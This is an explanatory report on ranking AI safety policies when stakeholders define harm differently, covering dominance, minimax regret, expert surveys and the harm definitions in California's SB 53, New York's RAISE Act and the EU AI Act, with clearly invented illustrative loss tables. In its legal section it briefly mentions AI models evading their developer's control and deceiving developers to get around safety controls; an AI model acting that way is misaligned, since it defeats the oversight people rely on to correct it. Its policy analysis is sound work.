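# Ranking AI safety policies when stakeholders disagree about what counts as harm

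## What does it mean to rank policies without agreeing on harm?

AI safety policies are the rules and practices that governments and developers use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing damage. A legislature might require companies to publish their safety test results or get permission before releasing a new model. A company might promise to stop training a system that shows certain dangerous abilities. Legislative time and regulators' budgets are limited, and some policies interfere with each other, so the people choosing among them need some idea of which are better.

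Ranking policies normally starts with agreement on what they should prevent, but there is no such agreement for AI. Some people take harm to mean mass death or the loss of human control over AI systems. Others mean discrimination, fraud and lost work. Still others count the benefits that people forgo when a government slows AI down or closes it off. A policy that looks excellent under one of these definitions can look pointless under another, and stakeholders may still disagree after they have settled every question of fact.

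Planners of reservoirs, flood defences and climate policy also face long time horizons, stakeholders who disagree and no reliable forecast, and they have developed a family of measures for comparing options under these conditions. To tell whether those measures can rank AI safety policies, we first have to state the problem exactly.

### Policies, futures and stakeholders

In 2018 McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, listed three things that such a comparison needs: the alternatives, a measure of how well each one performs, and the plausible future conditions in which to test them. Call a policy *a* and a future *s*. A future is one way the world might turn out, for example one in which advanced AI proves hard to control. When people dispute the measure of performance itself, the list needs a fourth item: the stakeholder *k*, a person or group whose view of loss the ranking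 has to take into account. Then

L_k(a, s)

is the loss that stakeholder *k* assigns to the outcome when policy *a* is in force and the future is *s*. Lower is better. The rule by which *k* turns outcomes into numbers is *k*'s loss definition. Two stakeholders can agree on how many people a policy would put out of work and how many months it would delay a useful product, and still write down very different numbers.

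The futures must be things that the policies don't change. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, which introduces philosophers to the planners' methods, Helgeson (2018) repeats decision theory's usual advice to divide the possibilities so that they are causally and probabilistically independent of the acts. "An AI catastrophe happens" is a poor choice of future because a good policy would make it less likely. "Powerful AI is hard to control" is a better one because it describes the technology, and the losses reflect whatever a policy does about it. Helgeson also points out that a planner has already decided a lot by the time a table of acts and states exists. Someone has chosen which policies to list as rows and which contingencies to list as columns, and the ranking can't include a policy that nobody thought of.

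### Why cost-benefit analysis stalls

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in the form that economists use under uncertainty, gives each policy an expected loss:

Σ_s p(s) × L(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of future *s*. For each policy, the analyst multiplies the loss in each future by that future's probability and adds up the products, then recommends the policy with the lowest total. L has no *k* in this formula because there is only one loss definition, just as there is only one set of probabilities. According to Helgeson, orthodox theory assumes beliefs and preferences rich enough to determine one probability distribution and one cardinal utility function, which is a scale where the distances between numbers matter as well as their order.

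Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in the RAND Corporation study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, grant that where those conditions hold, the method is the only logically consistent basis for a decision. But they doubt that the conditions hold for long-term problems with many parties, and climate change is their main example. An analyst can ask experts for probabilities, but the available data support a wide range of futures, and contending parties will tend to pick the probabilities that favour the policy they already want. A disagreement about values can then look like a disagreement about likelihoods. The same could happen with AI. Someone who thinks a halt to development would sacrifice too much has a motive to say AI is easy to control, and someone who wants a halt has a motive to say the opposite. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*,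 makes the related argument that in such cases, methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

Using a single definition of loss also causes problems. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) studies a town that gains economically from polluting its lake but risks tipping the lake into a degraded state. It argues that a utility function fixed in advance often cannot capture what different decision makers want. Such a function also hides the tradeoffs among their goals and omits anything it wasn't defined to include, such as the loss of a species with no price. Similarly, an AI policy analysis that counted only deaths would omit the harm done by a biased hiring system.

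### Deep uncertainty

Planners call this situation deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in those models, and "how to value the desirability of alternative outcomes". Later writers have followed this definition closely. McPhail and colleagues word the clause about value as disagreement over how important the various outcomes are, and RAND's current introduction to the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, also keeps that clause.

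A dispute over what counts as harm from AI falls within the standard definition. Practice has been narrower, though. Singh and colleagues note that the earlier robustness studies they cite each used a single objective function and did not report what happened to other goals. The 2003 RAND study went somewhat further. Its team scored every strategy for sustainable development on four measures. Two combined income and life expectancy, one for the rich countries and one for the whole world, and the other two added the condition of the environment. But the researchers chose the four measures themselves, and they say they cannot claim to represent the values of actual people.

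Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, proposed a rule for groups that must act together. The rule assumes that members share one utility function and differ only in the probabilities they assign. His model was the jury, whose members, in legal theory, take their values from the law as the judge states it and disagree only about the facts. Stakeholders in AI safety policy are more like jurors who also disagree about the law. One can still apply Savage's arithmetic to them, but without his reason for comparing one member's loss with another's, which was that all members measured loss in the same units.

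### Where the tools come from

The basic rules date from the middle of the twentieth century. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each option by its worst result. Savage thought this rule untenable when applied to plain costs and gains. In his example, a man has a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs him 1 unit either way. Using the old one costs him 10 if it is defective and gains him 1 if it is sound. If he judges only by the worst result, he throws the old ladder away no matter how many tests suggest it is sound. Savage preferred to measure how far an option falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances. He called this shortfall "loss", but it is now usually called regret, which leaves "loss" to mean how bad an outcome is. In 1956 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, described satisficing, in which people look for an option that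 meets their requirements rather than the best one. Martin Starr, a management scholar, added the domain criterion in 1962, which planners now use to count the share of cases in which an option is good enough.

These rules could be applied by hand to a small table, and cheap computing let planners apply them on a much larger scale. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, in which a computer model simulates each strategy in a very large number of possible futures. The analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many futures and many value systems, then use the computer to search for cases in which it fails. Many-objective robust decision making, the version that Singh and colleagues applied to the lake, adds a search algorithm that generates candidate strategies for several goals at once. Stakeholders see the tradeoffs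 before they state the lowest performance they will accept.

Practitioners do not always want these methods to produce a ranking. RAND says the methods are meant to help people find creative compromises rather than tell them what to do. Ranking AI safety policies is a more demanding use of them.

### An invented table of losses

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Every number in it is invented, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 100, and none is an estimate of what any policy would do. It compares four policies:

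- Disclosure: developers must publish what they know about the dangers of their models.
- Approval before release: a regulator must clear each advanced model before the public can use it.
- Pause: developers stop building more powerful systems for a time.
- Liability for present harms: developers pay for damage such as discrimination and fraud.

Three stakeholders each have one loss definition. C focuses on catastrophe, H on present harms and G on access to the benefits of AI. Advanced AI is easy to control in future 1 and hard to control in future 2. Column C2, for instance, holds the losses C assigns in future 2.

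| Policy (illustration only) | C1 | C2 | H1 | H2 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 10 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| Approval before release | 5 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Pause | 5 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Liability for present harms | 10 | 65 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

In the notation above, L_C(Disclosure, 2) = 80 means that the catastrophe-focused stakeholder counts a heavy loss if AI turns out to be hard to control and governments have only required disclosure. The access-focused stakeholder assigns the pause a loss of 80 in future 1 and 60 in future 2, reasoning that a pause gives up more when the technology would have been safe to use.

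### How far dominance goes

Policies can sometimes be compared without probabilities or agreement about harm. Policy *a* dominates policy *b* if L_k(a, s) ≤ L_k(b, s) for every stakeholder and every future, with a strictly lower loss in at least one case. Suppose a slow, badly run approval scheme has losses of 10, 50, 45, 55, 40 and 40. The approval scheme already in the table does at least as well in every column and better in five of the six, so all three stakeholders can reject the slow scheme without discussing what harm is. Savage applied the same principle to groups, saying that a group cannot seriously consider an act if another is at least as good in every member's eyes and better in someone's.

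The policies that survive this test form the Pareto set, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Switching from any of them to a policy that helps one stakeholder makes another worse off. The test compares numbers only within a column, so it does not matter whether 30 points mean the same to C as to H. Doubling every number in H's columns would not change the Pareto set.

In the illustration, none of the four policies is dominated. The pause has the lowest loss in C2, liability in H1 and H2, and disclosure in G1 and G2, so no policy dominates any of these three. Approval is not the sole best policy in any column, though it ties with the pause in C1. But disclosure and liability have higher losses than approval in C2 (80 and 65 against 45), and the pause has a higher loss in G1 (80 against 35), so none of them dominates approval. Dominance therefore eliminates no policy and ranks none above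 another.

Using only its own two columns, each stakeholder could rank all four policies by dominance. C's order is pause, approval, liability, disclosure; H's is liability, pause, approval, disclosure; and G's is disclosure, liability, approval, pause. Apart from ties, each order is the same in both futures, so no stakeholder needs to know how likely it is that AI will be hard to control. Even if everyone learned which future was the true one and dropped the three columns for the other, all four policies would still be in the Pareto set. The deadlock in this table therefore comes entirely from the loss definitions. In practice, a stakeholder's own ranking would often depend on the future too, and a forecast would then help more than it does here.

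A bigger table would probably not help. If losses were random and never tied, the chance that one of two policies would beat the other in all six columns would be 1 in 32, and each further column would halve it. The real chance is higher, because a policy that does well in one future often does well in similar ones. But Lempert and colleagues recommend testing strategies against hundreds to millions of scenarios, and with that many columns even a plainly inferior policy is likely to come out ahead in at least one.

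Ranking the policies therefore requires comparing losses in one column with losses in another. In future 2, choosing approval over liability reduces the catastrophe-focused stakeholder's loss by 20 points and increases the present-harm-focused stakeholder's loss by 20 points. The table doesn't show whether 20 points is the same amount of loss for both.

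## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI harm?

The illustrative table gives each stakeholder a settled view of harm. In real arguments about AI, it is often hard to tell whether two people define loss differently or expect different outcomes, and survey questions often don't distinguish between the two.

### Facts and losses

In the table's notation, stakeholders have a factual disagreement when they differ about which future *s* is the true one, or about what would happen under policy *a* in that future. They disagree about loss when they agree on the outcome but assign different numbers to it. Evidence can settle a factual disagreement but may not help resolve a disagreement about loss.

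People easily confuse the two because an expected loss multiplies one by the other. Suppose Ann and Ben are comparing the pause with disclosure (the numbers are again invented). Ann thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of being hard to control, and that a pause would then reduce the loss by 60 points, as it does for stakeholder C. Ben puts the chance at 60% but thinks a pause would reduce the loss by only 10 points. Leaving aside what happens if AI is easy to control, both expect the pause to reduce the loss by 6 points, so they might give a pollster the same answer. If they then learned that AI is hard to control, Ann would value the pause at 60 points and Ben at 10.

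Many well-known survey questions don't show why people disagree. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and company leaders, that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with those words in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These percentages don't distinguish any students who disagreed because they thought extinction very unlikely from any who thought it possible but less pressing than poverty.

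Experts' answers also vary by profession. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. The table gives the average answers to five of the statements, whose wording is slightly shortened.

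| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

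Only the statement about turning AIs off is a plain question of fact. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgement about how much distant events should count. "Overstated" could refer to the risks' probability or their importance. Of the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think others exaggerate the probability of catastrophe but still consider the possible loss very large.

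The gaps between the professions are wide, but the safety group had only about ten people, most from one fellowship programme. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. The survey dates from early 2025 or before, and opinions about how far away AGI is have probably changed since.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to separate facts from values systematically. They used several language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, and sort each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. The first three belong on the factual side of the table. Evaluations, and often definitions, are part of a loss definition.

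On extinction and jobs, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions played a larger part in the disagreement about AI companionship. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, offered evidence that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest this evidence, but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner is the benefit she set out to measure.

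The design of Koçak and colleagues' study does not support the conclusion that better forecasts would end most of the argument about AI risk. The study compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic, but not people who worry about extinction with people who worry about discrimination, which is how stakeholders C and H differ. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluations from context, compared with about 9% of the factual claims.

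Even on a single topic, optimists and pessimists often did not contradict each other. Their conclusions were incompatible in 82% of optimist-pessimist pairs on extinction, but in only 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. In the remaining pairs, both speakers could be right. On jobs, for example, the optimist may expect new kinds of work while the pessimist expects hardship for the people displaced.

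### One scale for 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to measure many kinds of AI harm on a single scale. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, unemployment, weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

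For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to address them. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

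The rubric describes each level in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. Four of the ten appear here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most slight irregularities |
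| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

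Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching level 5 by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (AI systems with abilities such as deception or designing weapons), 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for concentration of power. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment).

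In this study, a risk could reach level 5, or catastrophe, in any of ten areas, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not the same as a 10% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on one area and neglected the rest. Two experts who both wrote 20% may therefore have been thinking of different events.

The researchers also caution that the entries at one level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Small changes to the entries could move some risks across the 10% line. The researchers had already changed one entry after a pilot test with six experts. They raised the lowest financial loss that counted as catastrophic from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion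 doesn't fit any level.

The study also shows how a difference in definitions can look like a difference in forecasts. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's figures. But the tournament that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison had a threshold of roughly 800 million deaths. Part of the gap probably comes from that threshold, and part from who answered. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Most of the panel came from universities and research organisations, and only nine members reported working at a frontier AI company, one that develops the most advanced models.

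The average severity scores do not give much of a ranking either. The five highest fell between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely level 5 was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and concentration of power. They also disagreed when asked to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists.

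### Where loss definitions differ

Some people judge how serious a harm is mainly by how many people it kills. Others think violating someone's rights or dignity is a grave harm even if nobody dies. The rubric puts institutionalised discrimination at level 3, alongside 1 to 99 casualties, and a stakeholder like H might find that far too low. One panel member who rated discrimination severely argued that "the cost to minority groups both financially and in lives lost is already high". This expert justified the rating by the deaths and financial losses that discrimination causes. A stakeholder who thinks unequal treatment is bad in itself would say that this argument leaves out the main point.

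People can disagree about rights even when the facts are fairly clear. Companies have trained AI models on large amounts of copyrighted work without asking its owners. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among people who research or build AI, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the general public. The practitioners may see little harm in training without consent, or may believe that asking permission is impractical, so even this question does not measure only whether people see a loss. The sample was small (76 practitioners and 212 members of the public), and the researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit.

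Stakeholders also disagree about how much future generations count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between them is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because extinction also prevents all the generations that might have followed. A stakeholder who accepts this could rate extinction as thousands of times worse than a disaster that kills a million people. The Delphi rubric cannot represent that view because it places both outcomes at level 5.

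Critics reply that focusing on the far future distracts from people whom AI is harming now. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, all known for research on the harms of language models, made this argument in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, and synthetic media that reproduce oppression. Koçak and colleagues describe a similar camp that advocates "responsible development" and sees the debate about extinction as a diversion from job losses and misinformation. This disagreement is partly factual, because people who value future lives as much as present ones can still ignore extinction if they think it very unlikely.

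Harm can also build up slowly. An expert on the Delphi panel described growing dependence on AI as "a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment" that becomes hard to reverse once institutions rely on it. Another expected gradual damage from many narrow AI systems, each pursuing its own goal slightly wrongly. Saeri and colleagues also cite the argument that power is spread across society partly because economies and states need people's labour and consent, and that this protection may weaken as AI replaces both.

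People can disagree about whether any of this will happen, which is a question of fact, or about whether the loss would amount to a catastrophe if no single day were catastrophic. A five-year horizon leaves out most of a decline that takes thirty years, and the researchers admit that experts may find it easier to picture the severe levels for security threats than for gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of the 24 risks for severity but eighth among the experts' greatest concerns. The researchers suggest that the broader question may have brought out worries about risks that are prominent outside an expert's own field, or that the experts may care about something the rubric does not capture.

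People who focus on access, like stakeholder G, count the loss of benefits AI would have brought as a harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", meaning lives that better medicine would save. On this view, a delayed cure and a poisoned water supply can be losses of the same kind. Many others think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. None of the rubric's ten areas counts forgone benefits, and Saeri and colleagues did not examine the costs or side effects of mitigation, so their results cannot show whether a policy that lowered all 24 risks would be worth having. Only 17% of the experts in Field's survey agreed with a related complaint, that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

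People also disagree about concentration of power. One member of the panel called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Some people object to domination itself and see harm whenever a few companies or governments gain control over everyone else, even if they govern well, while others see harm only when the powerful do damage. The rubric has no area for power itself, so experts had to translate it into areas such as democratic norms or financial loss. The illustrative table has no column for it either, so a stakeholder who cared about it would need to add one.

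People also disagree about who can suffer a loss. If some AI systems can be conscious, mistreating them might be a harm in its own right. The Delphi rubric had no area for harm to AI systems, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and when the researchers asked who was responsible for the risk, some experts had harm to AI systems in mind and others harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

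The experts' comments show that a person can think a harm is very unlikely but would be enormous if it occurred. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but wrote that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause suffering "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever put together". Another listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three most concerning risks. In Field's survey, 57% of the experts agreed that some present or future AIs may be moral patients.

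### What counts as harm in law

Legislators have had to choose definitions despite these disagreements. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

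That harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do at least one of three things in it:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out most of what stakeholder H cares about. Discrimination, loss of privacy and lost work do not count in themselves, however many people they affect. If a chatbot's mistaken medical advice killed 60 patients over a year, the deaths would not count, because they did not come from a single incident and giving bad advice is not on the list. Large-scale fraud by an unsupervised AI could count as theft, but only if one incident cost more than $1 billion. Ten thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would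 not qualify, even though they would cost $10 billion in total.

The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, from information that is publicly available in similar form, and from falls in the value of company shares. Its opening findings mention benefits such as advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, and recommend balancing benefits against risks. But its definition of catastrophic risk does not count a delayed benefit as a loss.

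SB 53 requires developers to report a broader category of incidents to the state, called "critical safety incidents." These include a loss of control that injures even one person. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone focused on catastrophe would see good reason to record such a warning sign, but reporting it would be hard to justify under a definition of loss that counted only damage already done.

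New York's RAISE Act originally used a different threshold from California's. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the two states' laws and lists New York's threshold of 100 beside California's 50. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also set a threshold near New York's, at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

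New York's amending bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has since replaced "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its list of three kinds of conduct and its exclusions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two definitions are now the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, but the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A cyberattack that seriously injured 70 people would have fallen below New York's original threshold for people harmed, but it will exceed the new one.

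The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not set a minimum number of victims. It uses "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the effects must be able to spread at scale. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

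- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A hiring system that unlawfully rejected women could therefore cause a serious incident in Europe without posing a catastrophic risk under the American laws. The European wording covers more of H's concerns but gives less guidance about how large a harm must be, since somebody has to decide which impacts are "significant" and which harms are "serious". Lost work counts only if it harms society or breaches someone's rights. Neither European definition mentions harm to AI systems themselves or counts the benefits people lose when a model is released late or never. The American definitions also leave out these lost benefits, which are the losses that concern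 G.

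## How does minimax regret rank policies?

Each of these laws adopts one definition of harm. Minimax regret lets an analyst keep several definitions and still produce one ranking. For each stakeholder and each possible future, the analyst measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy on the list. The policy whose largest shortfall is smallest ranks first.

### The formula

Regret is the term in square brackets below, where *b* stands for any policy on the list. Each policy's score, R(a), is its largest regret:

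R(a) = max over k and s of [L_k(a, s) − min_b L_k(b, s)]

The policy with the lowest score ranks first. Because the maximum is taken over stakeholders and futures together, each pair of a stakeholder and a future counts as one case, so the illustration has six cases, one for each column. The arithmetic is the same whether two cases differ in facts or in values, but the comparison assumes that a point of regret means the same to C, H and G.

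Climate economists have already treated a dispute about values this way. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) addresses disagreement over the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future cost counts for less than a present one. The right rate depends partly on how fast the economy will grow and partly on how much future generations matter. The paper combines seven rates, from 1% to 7%, with six climate models and treats each of the 42 pairs as a possible true state of the world. A policy designed for a 2% rate had the smallest maximum regret under all nine sets of cost and damage assumptions tested.

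DeCanio and colleagues admit that this is a "radical departure" from standard theory when people's values really conflict. They defend it as a way to build consensus, because the rule limits how badly the chosen policy can do by anyone's standards.

The table below gives the regrets for the four policies. In column C2, for instance, the pause has the lowest loss, 20, so liability, with a loss of 65, has a regret of 45.

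| Policy (illustration only) | C1 | C2 | H1 | H2 | G1 | G2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Liability for present harms | 5 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| Disclosure | 5 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 40 | 75 |

Minimax regret ranks approval first, followed by liability, disclosure and the pause. Approval's largest regret is in G1, where it does 30 points worse than disclosure for the access-focused stakeholder. Liability and disclosure have their largest regrets in C2, where they do 45 and 60 points worse than the pause. The pause has its largest regret in G1, where it does 75 points worse than disclosure.

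Approval is never far behind the best policy in any column. If G objects to a regret of 30, the other stakeholders can reply that every alternative gives somebody a regret of at least 45. Savage made the same argument for his group rule, which chose the act that minimized the largest shortfall for any member.

### Why planners use it

Planners of electricity networks, flood defences and waste systems use minimax regret, sometimes under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give two reasons for its appeal. The rule needs no probabilities. It is also a fixed procedure, which makes it harder to accuse public planners of favouring one firm when their decisions can cost individual firms a great deal of money.

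The other reason is that regret leaves out losses that no policy can avoid, while Wald's older rule, which minimizes the largest loss, counts them. In the illustration both rules put approval first, since the largest losses are 50 for approval, 65 for liability and 80 for both disclosure and the pause. Suppose there is also a third future, in which AI is so hard to control that no policy helps much. C's losses there are 97 under disclosure and liability, 96 under approval and 95 under the pause, while H and G lose the same as in future 2. Wald's rule now picks the pause because its largest loss is one point lower than approval's, even though C loses almost as much under every policy. C's regrets in the third future are only 2 for disclosure and liability, 1 for approval and 0 for the pause, so the regret ranking stays the same.

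Anderson and Zachary describe a similar problem in British energy planning. If homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country must pay for hydrogen infrastructure no matter how many power stations it builds. A planner who minimized the largest cost could end up basing the number of power stations on that infrastructure bill.

They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Minimizing the largest cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the largest regret gave 0.329. Both rules did much better than choosing at random, which would average 0.5, and the difference between them was small.

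### A hundred models of climate and the economy

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), a large recent application, builds 100 models by combining five scenarios for population and economic growth, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, it calculates the path of emission cuts that would be best if that model were true, then tests all 100 paths in all 100 models.

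The path with the smallest maximum regret brings carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, sooner than about 80% of the candidates. Peak warming under it averages 2.2°C and doesn't exceed 2.6°C in any model, compared with up to 5°C across all combinations of path and model. The path with the best average result, if every model is equally likely, reaches zero nearly thirty years later.

The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The highest regrets came from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

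Unlike DeCanio and colleagues, this team used one measure of welfare in its main analysis and varied the discounting only as a check. In this report's terms, the study has 100 futures and one stakeholder.

### How the menu changes the ranking

Regret compares a policy with the best one on the list, so a change to the list can change the ranking. Suppose somebody proposes a fifth policy, a Use ban, which forbids using AI in services or decisions that affect the public but lets developers keep building it. Its invented losses are 10, 75, 5, 0, 90 and 90. It removes almost all of H's losses, does little for C and is terrible for G.

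| Policy (illustration only) | Largest regret without the ban | Largest regret with the ban | Deciding case with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for present harms | 45 | 45 | C2 |
| Approval before release | 30 | 50 | H2 |
| Disclosure | 60 | 60 | C2 and H2 |
| Pause | 75 | 75 | G1 |
| Use ban | – | 85 | G1 |

The ban comes last, but liability now beats approval, even though neither of those two policies has changed. The lowest loss in H2 has fallen from 30 to 0, which raises approval's regret there from 20 to 50. Liability's regret in H2 also rises, but only to 30, which is still below its regret of 45 in C2.

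Removing a policy can have the same effect. If a legislature rules out a pause as politically impossible, the best remaining policy in C2 is approval, with a loss of 45. Liability's largest regret drops to 20 and disclosure's to 35, while approval's stays at 30, so liability now ranks first. Approval ranked first in the original table only because the list included the pause, which ranked last.

Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the order of the others. Its pairwise choices can also form a cycle, as in Anderson and Zachary's example, where *y* beats *x*, *z* beats *y* and *x* beats *z*.

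They warn that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses among projects the firms propose, and AI developers and campaign groups also propose policies. They prove that someone who could add an option with any figures could make any policy win, provided that policy is the sole best in at least one case. In the illustration, the scale from 0 to 100 gives some protection. Because no loss can be below 0, approval's regret can never exceed its largest loss, 50, so no added policy could put disclosure or the pause ahead of it. This limit does not stop liability from overtaking approval, and liability's supporters would have a motive to exaggerate how well the ban protects people. If the ban's loss in H2 were 10 instead of 0, approval would stay first with a regret of 40.

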